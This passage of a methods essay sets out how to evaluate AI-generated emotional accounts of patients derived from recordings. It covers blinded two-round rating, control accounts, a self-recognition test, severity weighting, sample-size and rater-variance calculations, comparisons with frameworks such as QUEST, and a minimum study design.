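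Raters need a third option besides "true" and "false", because some claims can't be settled. Suppose that of 355 claims, 250 are true, 50 are false and 55 remain open. The error rate is 17% among the settled claims, but the rate across all 355 could be anywhere from 14% to 30%. Leaving out the open claims would favour a system that mostly writes things nobody can check.

### Judging in two rounds

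In the first round, raters see the claims and the data the system received, but are not told who or what wrote the text or how the patient really felt. They mark whether the data support each claim, and the evaluators then lock these answers. In the second round, raters receive the patient's self-report, diary and interview results, and mark whether each claim is true.

The raters also judge again whether the data support each claim. That doesn't depend on how the patient felt, so any change in their judgments shows how much knowing the answer sways them. The dementia study by Xu and colleagues could not measure this because its raters had the diagnosis from the start.

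Of the 142 health studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, 41 reported blinding their raters and 80 did not mention blinding. Blinding in that review means hiding whether a person or a model wrote the text, which is separate from hiding the right answer. In *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026), six experts rated anonymised EEG reports with the real clinical report beside them. That is a reasonable way to compare the reports, but it can't show whether the experts would have noticed an error without the real one.

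Raters may still recognise a model's style. Evaluators can make this less likely by giving every account the same length and layout, and they can check whether the blinding worked by asking raters to guess the source of each account.

The raters also have to suit the question. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) found studies in which clinicians judged how understandable or empathetic a text would be for patients. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) matched raters to questions better. Five physicians rated medical accuracy and potential harm, while ten lay people rated how easy the answers were to understand and how trustworthy they seemed.

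### Four controls and a matching test

An error rate means little without a comparison, so raters also judge four other accounts of each patient, mixed in with the system's.

| Control | How the evaluators make it | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written account | A clinician works from the same data | Whether the system does worse than a person with the same evidence |
| Generic account | Every patient gets one paragraph that would fit most of them | How much credit vague statements earn |
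| Another person's account | The system's text for a different patient with the same emotion label | Whether the text contains anything about this patient beyond the label |
| Account without the signal | The system runs with the recording removed and everything else unchanged | Whether the recording makes the text more accurate |

An account of another person serves as a control, like the bogus reports Moreland and Onstad used to test personality reports. The generic account could even score higher on accuracy than the system's, so raters should also mark how specific each claim is.

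Because every patient has all five accounts, the evaluators can compare them patient by patient. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for comparing two models on the same questions:

variance of the difference = variance A + variance B − 2 × correlation × √(variance A × variance B)

Pairing halves the variance of the difference between two conditions if their variances are equal and their correlation is 0.5. Small comparisons can still miss a real difference. With 50 items per condition, *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) could detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more in how often raters agreed.

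The patients can provide a further test. Each sees four accounts, one written from their own recording and three from other people's, and picks their own. Guessing would give 25%. Among 71 patients, 25 or more correct choices (35%) would occur by luck less than one time in twenty. If some patients recognise their account and the rest guess, then

share who recognise their account = (share correct − 0.25) / 0.75

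so a score of 40% corresponds to only 20% of patients recognising theirs.

The evaluators have to remove details that would give away the right account, such as the time of the recording or the mention of a sister. The test is harder if all four accounts come from people with the same label, because patients cannot use the label to pick out their own. A patient can still pick the right account from one true detail when the rest is false. A poor score could mean that the accounts are uninformative or that patients are bad at recognizing themselves, since Standing and Keays found that people could not reliably tell their own earlier answers about their personality from a stranger's. Repeating the test with therapists who know the patients would help to distinguish these explanations.

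### Three outcomes, reported separately

The evaluators measure *semantic quality* from the claims. They report error rates for each kind of claim, along with omissions, contradictions and the share of claims that raters could not settle.

*Clinical relevance* means a change in decisions. The evaluators randomly assign therapists to see a patient's ordinary file, the file with the emotion label, or the file with the full text. Comparing the last two groups shows what the full text adds beyond the label. Suppose 20 of 100 patients need a call. With the file alone, therapists phone 12 of them and 8 of the other 80. With the full text, they phone 15 of the 20 but also 20 of the other 80. The share of correct decisions falls from 84% to 75%, yet three more patients in need get a call. Whether that is an improvement depends on the relative harm of missed and needless calls, so the evaluation has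 to report the number of each.

The evaluation measures *confidence when the text is wrong* by asking each therapist to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the account is to be right. If the average is 82 for sound texts and 80 for seriously wrong ones, therapists can't tell them apart. As with overreliance, an average over all texts would hide this.

Combining the three outcomes into one score would let a high score on one outcome hide a low score on another. Suppose one system scores 90 for accurate claims, 80 for decisions and 40 for readers' caution about wrong texts, while another scores 70 on each. Both average 70, but readers are much more likely to believe the first system's mistakes. A better rule is to set a minimum score for each outcome before the study begins.

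Errors within an outcome also differ in importance. One way to weight them is to ask what a therapist who believed the claim would do:

severity score = (1 × minor errors + 5 × errors that could cause needless worry or action + 25 × errors that could hide a serious risk) / number of texts

The weights are value judgements, so clinicians and patients should choose them before anyone sees the results. Evaluators can then check whether other reasonable weights would change the conclusion. They should also report the number of severe errors separately, because 25 minor errors and one missed suicide risk would otherwise get the same score. If they find no severe errors in 71 texts, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take roughly 300 texts without a severe error.

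Yang, Ko and Woo found that only 12 of 71 health evaluations assessed potential harm. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to classify errors in medical summaries as part of a safety framework.

### How many texts

The number of claims needed to estimate an error rate is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected rate, d is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a rate of 15% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.05² ≈ 196.

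This assumes independent claims, but a system that misreads a recording will probably get several claims in the same text wrong. Vets have the same problem with cows from one herd. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes the usual correction, which multiplies the sample by a design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of claims per text and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same text. With five claims and a correlation of 0.2, D is 1.8. The study then needs 196 × 1.8 ≈ 353 claims, or 71 texts. If the standard deviation of the number of claims per text is half the average, Stevenson's formula for unequal groups raises this to about 81 texts. On one reading test for language models, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by ignoring such groups.

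The 71 texts should come from 71 people. *SEED-VII*, the dataset behind E²-LLM, has only 20 people. If claims about one person were as strongly correlated as claims in one text, 18 claims about each of the 20 people would give a margin of almost 8 points, even though 360 claims looks like enough. The usual corrections for grouped data can also understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups, according to *GYROval* (2026). For small grouped samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) got reliable intervals only from a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

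#### Kinds of claim and groups of patients

Seventy-one texts are enough to estimate one overall error rate, but that rate combines errors about heart rates with errors about relapses. If each text contains one claim about a cause, the study has only 71 such claims, and the margin of error for their error rate is about 8 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes 196 texts, or 369 if 40% of the causes are wrong. A study that reports a separate error rate for each kind of claim therefore needs at least 200 patients.

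Analyzing results by patient group requires an even larger sample. If a quarter of the 71 patients are over 65, that group's overall error rate will have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The study needs 89 texts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 15% and 25%.

#### Raters

Raters differ in strictness, and more texts can't remove that difference if the same few people judge them all. If every rater judges every claim, then approximately

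margin = 1.96 × √(variance from texts + variance between raters / number of raters)

The table shows the margin in percentage points when the standard deviation of raters' overall error rates is 6 points and when it is 2 points.

| Design | Raters differ by 6 points | Raters differ by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 71 texts, 3 raters | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| 142 texts, 3 raters | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| 71 texts, 6 raters | 6.9 | 5.2 |

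The second and third designs require the same number of judgements. Adding raters helps more than adding texts when raters differ a lot; otherwise, adding texts helps more.

This may partly explain why published advice conflicts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating more documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that using fewer items, with as many as 100 ratings each, could make results more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) shows that ignoring raters' habits can lower the p-value. In a simulated comparison of two models with 5,000 safety ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when the analysis ignored that the same people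 rated many conversations, and 0.045 when the analysis took this into account.

A pilot with about 20 texts and six raters would give a rough idea of how much raters differ, before the evaluators commit to a design.

### How this compares with published frameworks

The closest general guide is QUEST, a framework from Tam and colleagues that covers the quality of information, reasoning, style, safety and trust. For tools that support clinical decisions, it recommends at least 130 samples and six evaluators. The median study of such tools in their review had 22 samples and two evaluators, so following QUEST would be a large improvement. But the recommended numbers come from the upper range of earlier studies, not from a calculation of precision, so 130 texts could be more than enough to estimate an overall error rate and too few to support claims about causes.

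QUEST also recommends that evaluators discuss disagreements, revise the guidelines and rate again until agreement is high, for example a kappa of 0.7. This works for questions like whether a heart rate was above normal. But for a diagnosis of major depression, clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials reached a kappa of only 0.28, and a panel that reaches 0.7 through discussion may just have adopted the view of its most senior member. Evaluators should keep the original ratings and publish the level of agreement before discussion.

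Reporting guidelines, by contrast, are meant to make authors disclose what they did. Tam and colleagues list four for health AI: CLAIM for medical imaging, STARD-AI for diagnostic accuracy, CONSORT-AI for randomised trials and MI-CLAIM for clinical modelling. As of 2024, none specifically covered human evaluation of language models. Evaluators could still follow STARD-AI when they compare labels with interviews, and CONSORT-AI when they randomise therapists.

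The larger gap is in how QUEST handles psychological claims. It defines accuracy as factual correctness, which assumes that evaluators can find out the facts. It doesn't specify whose account determines what a person felt, what to do when nobody can establish a cause, or how to distinguish a description specific to one person from one that would fit anybody. It also blinds evaluators to the source of the text but not to the right answer.

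Scales designed for mental health can have the same gap. In *Exploring the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Summarizing Mental Health Counseling Sessions*, Adhikary, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) had professionals rate summaries for affective attitude, burden, ethicality, coherence, opportunity costs and perceived effectiveness. These criteria concern whether professionals would accept the summaries, and a false summary could score well on most of them.

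The EU's AI Act requires meaningful explanations of some decisions that involve high-risk AI, but it doesn't specify what "meaningful" requires in a clinic, as Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*. Ankolekar proposes testing whether patients can use an explanation, for instance by asking them afterwards what the system recommended and how confident it was. This test would be a valuable addition for texts that patients read, but people can understand and act on a false account as easily as a true one.

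### Cost, privacy and a minimum version

In the study by Chung and colleagues, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours judging 13,290 claims, with three clinicians per claim, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that speed, three raters would need about 120 hours for 200 of the system's texts, plus 170 hours if they also judged the four controls for 71 of the patients. The second round, the interviews and the therapists' time would add to this total. Checking a ten-minute recording may be quicker than searching a hospital record, and software can check claims about heart rate with almost no effort.

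A model judge could take over some of the work if it first performs well on claims that people have rated. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a model can replace human raters, recommends checking the model on at least 100 items, and its experiments used three human ratings per item. Privacy may limit the choice of model. In *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild*, the agreement covering the patient data ruled out closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude, so the researchers used an open one. *Large Language Models in Mental Health Care* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that running a model locally avoids sending such data to an outside company.

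The matching test also raises a privacy problem because it shows patients accounts of one another. Removing names may not protect patients who attend the same clinic. The evaluators could run this test with consenting volunteers from outside the clinic.

A cheap study can be worse than none if people take its result as reassurance about something it didn't test. For example, a clinic might buy a system it would otherwise have treated with caution because three doctors who already knew the answers gave an average rating of 4.3 out of 5. Still, a small developer could fairly object to making the full design a condition for early research, since requiring 200 patients might prevent any evaluation when a cheaper one would have been useful.

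The cheapest tests should therefore come first, since they can rule out a bad system within days. If the text barely changes when the developer removes the recording or substitutes someone else's, there is no reason to recruit patients. A system that passes could go on to a minimum version:

- 71 people, with one text each, drawn at random so that wrong labels appear at their natural rate
- a private self-report from each person before they see anything
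- two raters, blind to the source and at first to the self-report, who judge each claim separately
- one control, another person's account with the same emotion label
- error rates with margins, the number of unsettled claims and the raters' agreement before any discussion
- readers' confidence in the right and wrong texts

At 2.4 minutes per judgement, one round would take the two raters about 57 hours in total. This version leaves out the clinical interviews and the randomised therapists, so it can't support any claim about disorders or benefits to care. A developer who uses only this version should also prevent the system from writing statements like "her depression is returning".
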